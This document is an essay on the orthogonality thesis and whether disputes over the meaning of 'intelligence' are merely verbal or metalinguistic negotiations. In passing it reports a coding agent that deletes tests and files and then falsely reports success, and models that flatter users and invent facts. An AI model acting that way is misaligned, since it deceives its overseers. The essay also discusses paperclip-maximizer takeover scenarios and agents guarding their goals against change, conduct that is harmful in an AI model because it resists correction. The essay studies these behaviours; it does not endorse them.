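# Metalinguistic negotiation over what the word "intelligence" should mean

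## The orthogonality thesis and the charge that the dispute is only about a word

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any ultimate aim. It plays a large part in arguments that artificial intelligence may endanger humanity. Some of its many critics think that a truly intelligent machine would recognize that a goal was worthless and drop it. Others would not call a machine "intelligent" if it kept such a goal. This second objection may be about language rather than machines, since both sides could agree about the machine and differ only over what to call it. Philosophers of language use the term "metalinguistic negotiation" for disputes in which speakers use a word in competing ways to press for competing views of what it should mean.

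### What the thesis claims

Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) gave the thesis its usual wording: "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Put more plainly, an agent could be as clever or as dim as you like and still have almost any final goal, though Bostrom qualifies this with the phrase "more or less". An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, so a position on one does not determine the position on the other. Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and motivation on the other, where each point represents a logically possible agent. A brilliant agent might have no fundamental goal except to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, and another agent might care only about the number of paperclips.

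The phrase "more or less" covers some exceptions. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the original thesis is false if taken literally, and he defends a narrower version. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, such as wanting to be much less efficient, because an agent with that goal would not stay intelligent for long. He also excludes goals so complicated that they would cripple the agent, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to describe.

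The remaining claim is about possibility. Bostrom notes that the thesis does not imply that it would be easy in practice to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, an entry on the AI Alignment Forum, stresses that the thesis requires only that at least one suitable agent exist among all possible designs, even if some designs cannot hold some goals. Showing that engineers are unlikely to build a paperclip machine therefore would not refute the thesis, nor would proving it show that they will build one.

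The thesis matters to arguments about AI risk because it blocks the reply that a machine clever enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough to be good. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument for a risk of human extinction from two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and the second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. Without the second premise, one could accept that such a machine is coming and still expect it to behave well.

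### Two senses of "intelligence"

In the goal-neutral sense, "intelligence" means skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. In the goal-laden sense, it means a capacity that includes judging, choosing or revising goals well.

Bostrom deliberately chose the goal-neutral sense. He avoided the word "rationality" because some philosophers use it to mean more than he intended, and he illustrated the problem with a character from Derek Parfit. The man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way unless they will fall on a Tuesday, so he would rather face agony on a Tuesday than a slight ache on any other day. Parfit argued that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom took no side on that and needed only the point that the man could still plan and predict superbly, and so could be intelligent.

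Critics have argued for a broader meaning of "intelligence". *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a critical study of how people talk about artificial general intelligence, suggests that the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing could count as a form of intelligence. Müller and Cannon think that anything with general intelligence, the kind humans have, would be able to reflect on its goals and perhaps revise them. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) treats evolved intelligence as value-laden from the start, on the grounds that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. Being value-laden in this sense is not quite the same as choosing goals well, but it is equally hard to reconcile with a clean separation of intelligence from goals.

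Suppose A says, "A machine that turns the world into paperclips could be superintelligent," and B answers, "No, nothing that pursues so stupid a goal is intelligent." The machine is a stock example in this literature. In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) describes an AI whose goal is to maximize paperclip production. It reaches superintelligence and turns the entire world, including every human, into a heap of paperclips.

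Suppose further that A and B agree on everything the machine can and will do. Both expect it to out-plan any government, to predict accurately what moral philosophers would say about its conduct, and to go on making paperclips regardless. They also agree on how likely it is that somebody will build it. A may find the goal as worthless as B does, since, as Yudkowsky points out, believing that paperclip maximizers are possible does not imply approval of paperclips.

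### When a dispute is merely verbal

A merely verbal dispute is an exchange that looks like a disagreement but disappears once the parties see that they use a word differently. David Chalmers's leading example in *Verbal Disputes* comes from William James. A man walks rapidly around a tree while a squirrel moves on the trunk, so that the trunk always stays between them. Does the man go round the squirrel? James replied that it depends on what one means by "going round". The man obviously does if it means passing from the north of the squirrel to the east, south and west, but obviously does not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then on its right, behind it and on its left. Nobody in the quarrel had a false belief about where the man or the squirrel was, and they had no reason to continue once James had drawn the distinction.

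Chalmers counts a dispute over a sentence as verbal when the parties disagree about the meaning of some expression in it and the dispute arises wholly from that disagreement. For the dispute to be *merely* verbal, nothing important can depend on how people use the expression. A dispute over "murder" can fail this condition, because a court that has to decide whether a killing was murder cannot ignore what the word means. Cohnitz (2020) writes in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is correctly diagnosed as merely verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over.

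The exchange between A and B looks like a good candidate for a dispute that is only about a word. Chalmers describes a common test that works well as a sufficient condition, though he does not think it catches every case. One asks what the disputed sentence amounts to for each party, and then whether the parties agree about the truth of both versions. For A, "the machine is intelligent" amounts to "the machine is highly skilled at reaching its goals". B accepts this as true, having already agreed about what the machine can do. For B, the sentence amounts to something like "the machine is skilled at reaching goals and also judges well which goals to have". A can readily grant that this is false. Each therefore accepts what the other meant, and it is hard to find anything left to argue about except the word.

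Writers on A's side of the real debate have said much the same. Yudkowsky considers philosophers who define intelligence to include having reasonable ends, and replies that a definition "contrived to exclude paperclip maximization" does not change the machine's behaviour or power. If a machine can build Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, he does not care, for the practical purposes of AI safety, whether it is called intelligent. Armstrong thinks that "intelligence" has too many connotations and that "efficiency" is a better term, but he keeps the old vocabulary only because it is well established.

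But whether a dispute is verbal depends on who is having it. Chalmers illustrates this with James's squirrel. If two people agree that the man goes round some animal but disagree about whether it is a squirrel or a mouse, they have a factual dispute over the same sentence that James easily dealt with. B's line about stupid goals could likewise come from someone who thinks a machine fixed on paperclips would be bad at science. The stipulation excludes that person from the example, but some people in the literature do hold that view.

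### Words, concepts and conceptual ethics

A word is a piece of language, with a sound and a spelling. Concepts, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005), are the building blocks of thoughts, and philosophers agree on little else about them. Different words can express the same concept. An English speaker and a German speaker who both think that snow is cold have the same thought, built from the same concepts, but put it in different words. One word, or at least one spelling, can also express different concepts, as "bank" does when it refers to a financial institution or a river's edge. A and B both say "intelligent", but they appear to express two concepts with it, one goal-neutral and one goal-laden.

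Once A and B distinguish the two concepts, they can agree that the machine falls under one and not the other, but this leaves open which concept the word "intelligence" should express. That question belongs to conceptual ethics, the study of which concepts we should use and what our words should mean. *Conceptual Engineering and Conceptual Ethics* (Burgess, Cappelen and Plunkett 2020) explains that "ethics" here covers any standard by which one concept might be better than another, with no special place for moral standards. A concept might be better because it helps people understand something, marks a real division in nature, or leads a society that uses it to treat people more fairly.

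Bostrom engages in conceptual ethics, though he doesn't use the term, when he defends his chosen sense of "intelligence". He says the goal-neutral concept is the most relevant one for anyone trying to figure out what different kinds of systems would do. This is advice about which concept to use for a particular purpose, and a reader with a different purpose could reject it. *Unsocial Intelligence* has a different purpose, since it imagines a future in which intelligent agents can dissent about final goals and work with humans to determine which goals are worth pursuing. A concept of intelligence that excludes the choice of goals would be an odd starting point for that project.

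### Three verdicts on the exchange

An observer who overheard A and B could conclude that they don't disagree about anything. Their dispute would then be like the one over James's squirrel, and they could resolve it by using two words, perhaps "capable" and "wise", in place of "intelligent".

The observer might instead conclude that A and B disagree about what machines will do. The stipulation rules this out for them, but a good part of the published debate is a disagreement of this kind. Müller and Cannon observe that humans sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, and they see no good reason why a generally superintelligent agent would not. Häggström replies that if something prompts a paperclip maximizer to consider whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, it will still compare the two by the number of paperclips, because it has not yet changed its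 goal. Its present goal will therefore nearly always win. He allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that offers a huge number of paperclips in return for the change. The two sides make different predictions about the same machine, so a new definition of "intelligence" would not resolve their disagreement.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* also makes a factual claim when it calls scenarios in which an AI develops dangerous instrumental goals highly unrealistic, because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values. Yudkowsky, though impatient with definitions, leaves room for a factual objection and wants the thesis to be true in practice, not by a trick of definition. He distinguishes a strong form of the thesis, on which a paperclip maximizer need not be twisted, inefficient or defective in any way. This form would be false if such a machine could keep its goal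 only by failing to notice how pointless the goal is, and if that blindness made it less capable.

Definitions can still enter the factual debate. The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a supremely intelligent machine could not look beyond its narrow view and switch to a worthier goal. Häggström replied that if a machine did so, its goal had never been paperclip maximization, but something more like "make paperclips until you find a worthier goal". That answer depends on what "goal" means, and it leaves open whether the machines people build will behave as Lindenfors imagined.

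A and B may also disagree about what the word "intelligence" should mean. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Plunkett and Sundell (2023) distinguish a dispute, an exchange that appears to express a disagreement, from the disagreement itself, a rational conflict between states of mind. The earlier test, with its two paraphrases, shows at most that A's and B's literal claims are compatible.

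Their states of mind may still conflict. B may want to withhold a word of praise from a machine that would destroy everything of value, while A may want the word "superintelligent" to frighten people. If so, each uses "intelligent" hoping that others will use it the same way. Splitting the word into "capable" and "wise" would not satisfy them, because each would still want "intelligent" used in their own sense.

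Plunkett and Sundell have proposed reading some disputes about morality, law, aesthetics and metaphysics as metalinguistic negotiations, though they usually argue only that such a reading is plausible. No published work seems to apply their account to the orthogonality thesis, so the case for reading A and B this way has to rest on the account itself and on what the two sides have written.

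## The definitions that compete for the word

The goal-neutral and goal-laden senses each cover several definitions. Writers who define intelligence as skill at reaching goals disagree about whose goals count, while those who build particular goals into the definition disagree about what an intelligent agent has to do about them.

### Skill at reaching goals

Bostrom's definition is a stipulation, a decision about how to use a word in one piece of writing. By "intelligence" he means roughly the capacity for instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". Means-ends reasoning is working out how to achieve a given aim. A chess player who wants to lose without anyone noticing may have to see as many moves ahead as one who wants to win.

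The stipulation matters most when the question is whether a superintelligence would be moral. Bostrom argues that the orthogonality thesis survives even if there are objective moral facts and anyone who fully understands them is moved to act on them. A superintelligence might not fully understand them, because an agent could be flawless at instrumental reasoning and still lack a faculty it needs to do so. By his definition, this would not make it any less intelligent.

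Armstrong, who would have preferred the word "efficiency", also suggests "instrumental rationality" and the ability to solve problems effectively with limited knowledge and resources. He cares whether an agent can achieve its goals in general situations, however it works inside. By his benchmark, a human-level AI can do any task at least as well as an average human, including composing ironic limericks and debating the proper role of religion in politics. A machine could therefore be good at arguing about values, and count as intelligent in the goal-neutral sense, without holding any of those values.

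Armstrong informally defines an agent as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. An agent that ends up making ice cream in any circumstances has making ice cream as a goal, so even the word "goal" doesn't imply that the outcome is worth achieving.

### A measure built from rewards

Neither Bostrom nor Armstrong offers a way to put a number on an agent's intelligence. Legg and Hutter, in *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, do. They wanted a measure that would suit a monkey or a new learning algorithm as well as a person, since human intelligence tests don't work for animals and include tasks that are trivial for a computer. They extracted the most common features of existing definitions and arrived, informally, at the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. The formal version, which *Universal Intelligence* (2007) develops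 at greater length, is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The letter π (pi) stands for the agent, or more exactly for the rule it uses to choose its next action, given everything that has happened to it so far. An environment, μ (mu), such as a maze or a board game, responds to each action with an observation and a numerical reward. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1.

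K(μ) is the environment's complexity, the length in bits of the shortest computer program that can simulate it. The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is a weight that halves with every extra bit, so simple environments count for much more than complicated ones. Σ (sigma) means adding up the results over all environments a computer could simulate, and Υ (upsilon) is the total.

The real sum has infinitely many terms, but two are enough to show how it works. Suppose the agent can expect a reward of 0.8 in an environment of complexity 1 and 0.4 in an environment of complexity 2. (One or two bits would be too few to describe a maze.) The weights are 1/2 and 1/4, so the agent scores 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, compared with 0.75 for a perfect agent.

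The rewards come from the environment, and the formula has no term for the agent's own goals. A paperclip maximizer in the same two environments, neither of which rewards paperclips, might ignore the rewards, make paperclips with great ingenuity, and happen to collect 0.1 in each. Its score would be 0.05 + 0.025 = 0.075. Bostrom would call this machine highly intelligent, because it is very good at achieving its goal. It scores low because it is indifferent to the rewards. But a paperclip maximizer that expected rewards to bring it more paperclips later would collect them and could score well.

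The measure is still goal-neutral in that it does not rank goals by their worth. One environment might reward curing diseases and another counting sand, and only their complexity would affect their weight. But it measures how well an agent does at whatever the environment rewards, not how well the agent pursues a final goal of its own.

Armstrong's argument for the orthogonality thesis uses AIXI, the theoretical agent from which Legg and Hutter derived their measure of intelligence. AIXI is provably optimal at collecting rewards. Armstrong points out that one can pair any measurable goal with a signal that rewards the agent when the world meets that goal. AIXI pursues whatever reward signal it receives, so in theory there is a supremely capable agent for every such goal. No computer could run AIXI itself, though computable approximations exist. In this argument, intelligence is a property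 of the agent's general design, and the goal comes from the reward signal someone gives it.

Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. A different choice of weights can change which agent counts as more intelligent. An agent that could expect 0.4 in the simpler environment and 1.0 in the other would score 0.2 + 0.25 = 0.45, slightly less than the 0.5 scored by the agent in the original example. If both environments had a weight of one half, the new agent would score higher, by 0.7 to 0.6. So even a definition that does not rank goals by their worth requires somebody to decide which environments matter more.

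### Reasons for bringing goals in

One reason to tie intelligence to values is that a mind without values might not work at all. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defines values broadly, as systematic preferences. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is acting on a preference that protects it, since bitterness is a sign of poison. According to the paper, perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with such preferences because both helped animals survive. Animals' vision, for example, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background.

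The paper also makes a computational argument: an agent that tried to evaluate every possible course of action would never finish. With about 30 possible moves at each of about 60 turns, a chess game allows about 30^60 sequences, or 4 × 10^88, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A 500-word answer drawn from a 10,000-word vocabulary could take 10^2000 forms. An agent therefore needs a rough sense of what is relevant before it starts to reason, and the paper argues that values provide it. It concludes that forcing an AI to maximize a single quantity would make it less creative and adaptive, and so less intelligent even at reaching that one goal.

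This conclusion is about goal-neutral skill. The paper defines intelligence as the knowledge, heuristics and reasoning abilities that an agent uses to achieve goals, a definition Bostrom could accept. Its main objection to orthogonality is therefore about how minds work.

These values need not be admirable, since natural selection, according to the paper, promotes selfishness. Having a sense of what is relevant to a task is also different from judging that the task is worth doing, and even a paperclip maximizer would need an excellent sense of what is relevant to making paperclips.

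In *AGI is missing two kinds of intelligence*, Geudens (2026) focuses on the word "general" in "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Most definitions of AGI emphasize the range of problems a system can solve. Geudens objects that a system is not fully general if it can revise its strategies but not the premises and goals behind them. He proposes two further requirements. "Epistemic generality" is the ability of a system to re-examine and correct its model of the world, and "normative generality" is the ability to re-examine the goals and values it has been given. With normative generality, a system could recognize that a goal was incoherent, destructive, based on false premises or not worth pursuing.

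Geudens also has a political motive. Any agent has to rank values to act, and at present developers, company policies and laws determine the ranking. He has little confidence in governments as moral guardians of superintelligence, and he wants machines that can tell their creators that their goals are foolish. Readers with more faith in public institutions may find this argument less persuasive, but it is separate from his point about generality.

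His usage is mixed. When he warns that greater intelligence may only make a system with bad goals more efficient at going in the wrong direction, the word must have its goal-neutral sense. His requirement about goals applies to "general intelligence", so a paperclip maximizer could be very intelligent in his terms without being generally intelligent. He calls such machines "alarmingly capable idiots".

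In psychology, the case for a goal-laden definition has little to do with machines. *A Theory of Adaptive Intelligence and Its Relation to General Intelligence* (Sternberg, 2019) defines adaptive intelligence as intelligence that serves biological adaptation, which for humans always happens within a culture. Sternberg contrasts it with general intelligence, or *g*, the common factor behind people's scores on tests of abilities such as vocabulary, reasoning and memory. He argues that almost all definitions of intelligence mention adaptation to the environment, but that the tests measure something only vaguely related to it.

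Sternberg thinks that behaviour which threatens the survival of the species cannot be intelligent in a biological sense, however well the people responsible do on tests. His examples are antibiotics, which humans were intelligent enough to create but now overuse until they stop working, and technology whose air pollution has been linked to about 4.2 million deaths a year. He does not equate intelligence with survival alone, because cockroaches, which have existed for some 300 million years, would then rank among the most intelligent animals. His definition therefore also includes the ability to change one's environment or find a new one.

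Sternberg considers the reply that general intelligence is "orthogonal" to biological adaptation, and asks what intelligence is for, if not adaptation. A defender of the goal-neutral sense could answer that an ability that evolved because it helped survival can still serve other ends. Sternberg also expects the complaint that survival is a question of values, while a definition of intelligence should be value-free. He replies that it takes values to decide that number-series problems are a better sign of intelligence than preventing the destruction of the species.

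The definition has since become more moral. *Adaptive Intelligence* (2021), an article on education, makes the aim a long-term common good. An employee who wins a promotion by inventing a profitable industrial process that pollutes the environment has acted intelligently in their own interest, but not "adaptively intelligently". *Are "Extracurricular" Activities Really Extracurricular?* adds the skills and attitudes needed to create a better world. These aims can conflict, since a species might survive for a long time with most of its members miserable.

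### Noticing, revising and choosing well

The weakest form of the goal-laden sense requires only that an intelligent agent notice when its goals conflict. A stronger form requires the agent to revise its goals after reflection, and the strongest requires it to have good goals.

Noticing conflicts between goals barely departs from the goal-neutral sense. Someone who wants both to lose weight and to eat without restraint will plan badly if they don't notice the conflict. A machine with a single final goal avoids this problem because no other final goal can conflict with it. An agent can also notice a conflict without resolving it. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* treats some inconsistency as an advantage, because competing preferences moderate one another and help an organism adapt to new circumstances.

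Revising goals is harder to classify, because an agent that is intelligent only in the goal-neutral sense will sometimes have reasons to do it. Bostrom argues that an agent normally has reason to protect its final goals, since it is more likely to achieve them if it still has them in the future. But he also describes exceptions, in which changing a final goal serves goals the agent already has. An agent might make honouring its commitments a final goal, so that others would trust it enough to make deals. It might also discard part of a complicated goal that took up too much storage and was unlikely to matter.

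Critics such as Müller and Cannon mean a different kind of revision, in which the agent reflects on whether its goal is worth pursuing. Even this would not guarantee a good result, because a machine could reflect for a long time and then switch from making paperclips to a goal that is no better, such as making staples.

Only the strongest form, in which "intelligence" includes having good goals, rules out terrible goals and so makes the orthogonality thesis false by definition. Sternberg's definition is at or near this form, because it counts conduct as adaptively intelligent only if it serves survival or the common good. If the word requires only that an agent notice conflicts, the thesis is barely affected. If it requires revision after reflection, whether the thesis holds depends on where reflection would lead, which a definition cannot settle.

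A person can also judge goals well without having good ones. In one test problem in *Adaptive Intelligence*, an entrepreneur has tested a weight-loss supplement on 200 people. After three months, those who took it had lost an average of 21 pounds, compared with 1 pound in the placebo group. A venture-capital firm wants advice on whether to invest $5.5 million. Good responses include questions about side effects, addiction, and who can safely take the supplement. Scorers judge how far a response helps achieve a common good.

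The paperclip maximizer that A and B discussed could write an excellent response, since it can predict what moral philosophers would say. Its response would show that it could evaluate a project, but not that it cared about the people who took the supplement.

Some research on humans separates ability from the attitude that directs its use. *An Empirical Test of the Concept of the Adaptively Intelligent Attitude* (Sternberg, Soleimani Dashtaki and Baydil, 2024) illustrates the difference with Sherlock Holmes's brother Mycroft, who is more gifted than Sherlock but does almost nothing with his gifts. In the study, nearly 190 undergraduates completed a 37-item questionnaire about such attitudes and two tests of fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. Their questionnaire scores were unrelated to their test scores.

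The result loosely resembles orthogonality, since the students' attitudes varied independently of their measured ability. But it is weak evidence. All the students attended one selective university, so their abilities probably covered a narrow range, which makes a correlation harder to detect. They also reported their own attitudes, and the questionnaire did not measure their final goals. Sternberg and his co-authors still think that intelligence has both an ability component and an attitudinal one.

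### Keeping "wisdom" as a separate word

Sternberg finds it inadequate to describe people who endanger their own species as intelligent but unwise. In earlier work he had made wisdom one part of "successful intelligence", alongside creative, analytical and practical skills. Someone who invented a weapon that could destroy civilization, made sure it worked and arranged its flawless delivery could still rate highly on this account. If each part were marked out of 10, a person who scored 10 for each of the three skills and 0 for wisdom would average 7.5. The inventor would lose the high rating only if wisdom were required for it.

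*Architectural Wisdom* (Chang, 2026) excludes wisdom from intelligence: "Wisdom governs optimization; intelligence performs it." In one example, a coding agent told to clean up a software repository deletes tests, removes inconvenient files and reports success. Chang considers the agent intelligent enough to carry out the instruction but not wise enough to understand what it should have left alone.

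Chang would add a separate layer to AI systems to control what they optimize. Before the system acted, this layer would have to specify how far into the future consequences count, which people they count for, and which losses could not be undone. It would refer hard cases to humans. Chang does not claim that the layer would make a machine virtuous or able to compute the right answer to every moral question. This is a more modest idea of wisdom than Sternberg's, which involves positive ethical values and the pursuit of a common good.

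One objection is that a sufficiently intelligent agent would do all this without an extra layer, because looking ahead and avoiding irreversible losses help with almost any goal. Chang replies that more optimization does not by itself give a system the authority to question its objective, and cites Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which Chang accepts and which would be false if intelligence implied wisdom. But the thesis concerns intelligence in the goal-neutral sense. It can support the claim that instrumental skill does not imply wisdom, but it can't show that the word "intelligence" should cover only instrumental skill.

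Chang also observes that language models have become far more capable over three years but still flatter their users and make things up. This is a fair point about the systems built so far, though it is weaker evidence about much more capable ones. Chang accepts that the boundary between intelligence and wisdom is not sharp and that wisdom is harder to measure.

*Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots* also distinguishes intelligence from wisdom. It compares intelligence to the scientific method, which can show that something is true without showing that it is right to use it. The paper reserves "wisdom" for using knowledge to make good decisions, and links it to *phronesis*, the ancient Greek term for practical wisdom.

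Chang and Geudens both use the paperclip maximizer as a warning, and both want AI systems that can question the goals people give them. Chang thinks the maximizer's intelligence is unimpaired but that it lacks wisdom, while Geudens thinks it lacks general intelligence. They also disagree about who should have final authority to revise a system's values. Chang would leave this to legitimate human governance, while Geudens objects to a machine that can never revise its own most important premises.

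## How people argue about a word's meaning by using it

Bostrom and Sternberg define "intelligence" so differently that they would often disagree about what to call intelligent. Plunkett and Sundell (2013), in *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms*, argue that people can use a word in different senses and still have a real disagreement, rather than just talk past each other, and that many ordinary arguments work this way. On their view, a real disagreement between Bostrom and Sternberg would not show that they mean the same thing by "intelligence".

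### From disagreement to shared meaning

The best-known example of the inference comes from R. M. Hare's *The Language of Morals* (1952). A missionary arrives on an island of cannibals and calls people "good" when they are meek and gentle. The cannibals also use "good" as a general word of praise, but for people who are bold and collect more scalps than average. (Plunkett and Sundell reject the stereotype and discuss the case only because of its influence.) Hare thought the missionary and the cannibals obviously disagree. He reasoned that if "good" meant something like "doing no murder" to the missionary and "productive of maximum scalps" to the cannibals, both could be right, and they would not disagree. They must therefore mean the same thing by it. Since they apply the word to such different people, Hare concluded that its meaning lies in the attitude it expresses.

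Peter Lasersohn reasons in the same way about a less serious example. On one theory, "Roller coasters are fun" means that they are fun for the speaker. Lasersohn objects that if one person says this and another denies it, the theory implies that they have not contradicted each other and have no reason to think they disagree. A. J. Ayer accepted the inference but kept a theory on which people mean different things, and he conceded the paradoxical conclusion that they never really dispute about questions of value.

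Plunkett and Sundell think the inference depends on a hidden step. They call a dispute canonical if what one speaker literally says conflicts with what the other literally says. Ordinary statements conflict if they can't both be true. Some philosophers think moral sentences express plans or desires, so the definition also counts two plans as conflicting if nobody could carry out both.

Plunkett and Sundell accept that speakers in a canonical dispute very probably mean the same thing by their words, because people who used the words differently would be unlikely to contradict each other. But they deny that every real disagreement is expressed in a canonical dispute. Without that assumption, a real disagreement doesn't show that the speakers mean the same thing.

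### Disagreeing without contradicting each other

To defend this, they need an account of disagreement that assumes nothing about language. Their principle is that if two people disagree, each accepts something rationally incompatible with what the other accepts. This may be a belief, a plan or something similar. The two people need not have spoken to each other. The philosopher David Lewis disagreed with Hegel about philosophical method, though Hegel died more than a century before Lewis was born, and President Obama came to disagree with his own earlier view of gay marriage.

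As worded, the principle gives only a necessary condition for disagreement. Plunkett and Sundell also rely on the converse, that people who accept incompatible things do disagree. This is plausible for beliefs but less obvious for desires, since two people who both want the last slice of cake may not disagree about anything. Their main examples avoid the problem because the speakers have conflicting views about what people should do.

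People can disagree even when what they literally say is compatible. Suppose someone says, "There is one proton in the nucleus of a helium atom," and someone else replies, "No, there are two." According to a theory that goes back to the philosopher Paul Grice, "one" literally means "at least one". Listeners take it to mean "exactly one" because a speaker who knew of more would normally have said so. A helium nucleus has exactly two protons, so on this theory both sentences are literally true. The speakers still disagree, because the first believes there is exactly one proton and has communicated this mistaken belief without literally stating it.

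Linguists dispute this theory of number words, so Plunkett and Sundell offer another example. A teacher says that Sally, a bright pupil with a short attention span, "was able to solve" the last problem on a test, which suggests that she solved it. A colleague objects that she chose to quit before she reached it. Sally may well have had the ability, so the two statements are compatible, but the teachers disagree about whether she solved the problem.

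In both examples, the speakers mean the same things by their words. Both chemists, for instance, use "one" and "proton" in the same way. The examples show only that a disagreement can be real even if the speakers convey it indirectly. Plunkett and Sundell still have to show that this can happen when the speakers mean different things by a word.

### Tallness, chili, a racehorse and torture

People usually say "Feynman is tall" to tell someone about the physicist Richard Feynman's height. Barker (2002), in *The Dynamics of Vagueness*, imagines a party where the sentence has a different use. Feynman is standing nearby, where everyone can see how tall he is. A visitor asks what counts as tall in this country, and the host replies that around here, Feynman is tall. The visitor learns that the local threshold for "tall" is no higher than Feynman's height, but learns nothing new about the height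 itself.

Barker models both uses by listing the possibilities a listener has not yet ruled out. Suppose the listener knows the threshold is 180 centimetres, but doesn't know whether Feynman is 183, 181, 179 or 177 centimetres tall. "Feynman is tall" rules out 179 and 177. Now suppose the listener knows Feynman is 181 centimetres tall, but doesn't know whether the threshold is 184, 182, 180 or 178. The same sentence rules out 184 and 182. People are normally unsure about both the facts and the threshold, so Barker thinks most uses of a vague word convey a little about each. Exact measurements are an exception, because "Bill is six feet tall" gives no information about what counts as tall.

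The host's reply is a metalinguistic usage. The host uses "tall" to describe Feynman, rather than mentioning the word as one does in saying that "tall" has four letters, but the visitor still learns something about the word. Plunkett and Sundell extend the case by adding a guest who objects, "No, Feynman is not tall." The host and the guest agree about Feynman's height but disagree about how people in the area use "tall." This is a factual disagreement, which they could probably settle by listening to how others there talk.

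In the next case, there is no established usage to discover. Oscar and Callie have both tasted the chili they are cooking. Oscar says that it is spicy, and Callie says that it isn't spicy at all. They agree about how it tastes, and no rule determines how hot a dish must be to count as spicy in their kitchen. They set the threshold at different points, so each says something true. But Oscar also conveys that they should use "spicy" in a way that applies to this chili, and Callie conveys that they should not. These two views are incompatible. The exchange is a metalinguistic negotiation because Oscar and Callie disagree about how people *should* use a word.

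But Oscar and Callie still share a general understanding of "spicy", roughly "hotter than the relevant threshold", and disagree only about where the threshold should be. The third case concerns a word without such an adjustable threshold. It comes from the philosopher Peter Ludlow, who heard a heated debate on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat belonged on a list of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. One speaker said Secretariat was an athlete and the other denied it, though both knew how fast and strong the horse was and which races he had won.

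Suppose that one of them always applies "athlete" to some non-human animals and the other never does, even when both know all the facts. Plunkett and Sundell take this as evidence, though not proof, that the speakers express different concepts with the word. Philosophers who think that meaning depends partly on the speech community may disagree. If the concepts do differ, each speaker says something true in their own sense of "athlete" and recommends that sense by using it. People can therefore negotiate a word's standing meaning as well as a threshold.

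Ludlow (2008), in *Cheap Contextualism*, has a more sweeping theory, on which people constantly coin and sharpen meanings as they move between groups. A chemist's standards for "water", for instance, may exclude what flows in the Hudson River. Ludlow still thinks there can be better and worse reasons for defining a word a particular way. Plunkett and Sundell are sympathetic to this theory but don't rely on it. Their analysis of the Secretariat case works even if most words have stable meanings.

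People who argue this way may not think they are arguing about a word. Many people were upset when the sports network ESPN included the racehorse Secretariat among the top 50 athletes of the century. The columnist who recalls this in *Still the Greatest 44 Years Later* (The Sport Digest, 2017) was instead upset that the horse came only 35th. "By any definition, a race horse is an athlete," he wrote. This is false if somebody's definition includes only humans, but it is a natural thing to say if the point seems too obvious to need a definition.

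The fourth case concerns waterboarding, an interrogation method that makes prisoners feel that they are drowning. In a policy debate, one speaker says it is torture and another says it is not. The first follows the United Nations, which defines torture as any act that inflicts severe physical or mental suffering to obtain information or to punish. The second follows a former practice of the US Justice Department, which counted an act as torture only if it caused pain as severe as that of death, organ failure or permanent impairment of a significant body function. Each speaker may be right by their own definition, but Plunkett and Sundell point out that one can still ask which definition is better for a debate about how to treat prisoners.

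"Torture" is plausibly a thick term, a term that both describes and evaluates. "Athlete" may be one too, at least when people use it to praise. Plunkett and Sundell therefore think their analysis could apply to many of the moral and evaluative disputes that interest philosophers.

### Why the choice of a word can matter

Oscar and Callie agree about how the chili tastes, but they have a reason to argue over whether it is "spicy", because cooks tend to stop adding spice once they have agreed to call a dish that. The word would have this effect wherever they set the threshold. Similarly, people honour those they call "athletes" and may reward them with money. Plunkett and Sundell call this kind of effect a word's functional role. It need not be part of the word's meaning, since it can come entirely from people's habits. Even if "athlete" meant only "trained competitor in a physical contest",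 the speakers on the radio would have a reason to care who was called one.

Plunkett and Sundell apply the same idea to morality by adapting a thought experiment from Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Bob comes from Earth, where they suppose that "morally right" means roughly "maximizing overall utility". Chris comes from a distant planet where the same words mean "in accord with the Categorical Imperative", Immanuel Kant's supreme principle of morality. Bob says that lying to promote human happiness is often morally right, and Chris says that it never is. Their statements are compatible, because Bob and Chris mean different things by "morally right". But people on both planets use those words to help decide how to treat others and what to hold them responsible for, and Bob and Chris disagree about which concept should have that role.

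One objection is that Bob and Chris would disagree even if they never met and so could not negotiate. Plunkett and Sundell reply that each already has a view about which concept should guide people's lives, and these views conflict whether or not anyone expresses them. If the two do meet, they can also argue about which concept to pair with the words "morally right". The same reply would apply to "intelligence", which psychologists, philosophers and computer scientists have often defined without addressing one another.

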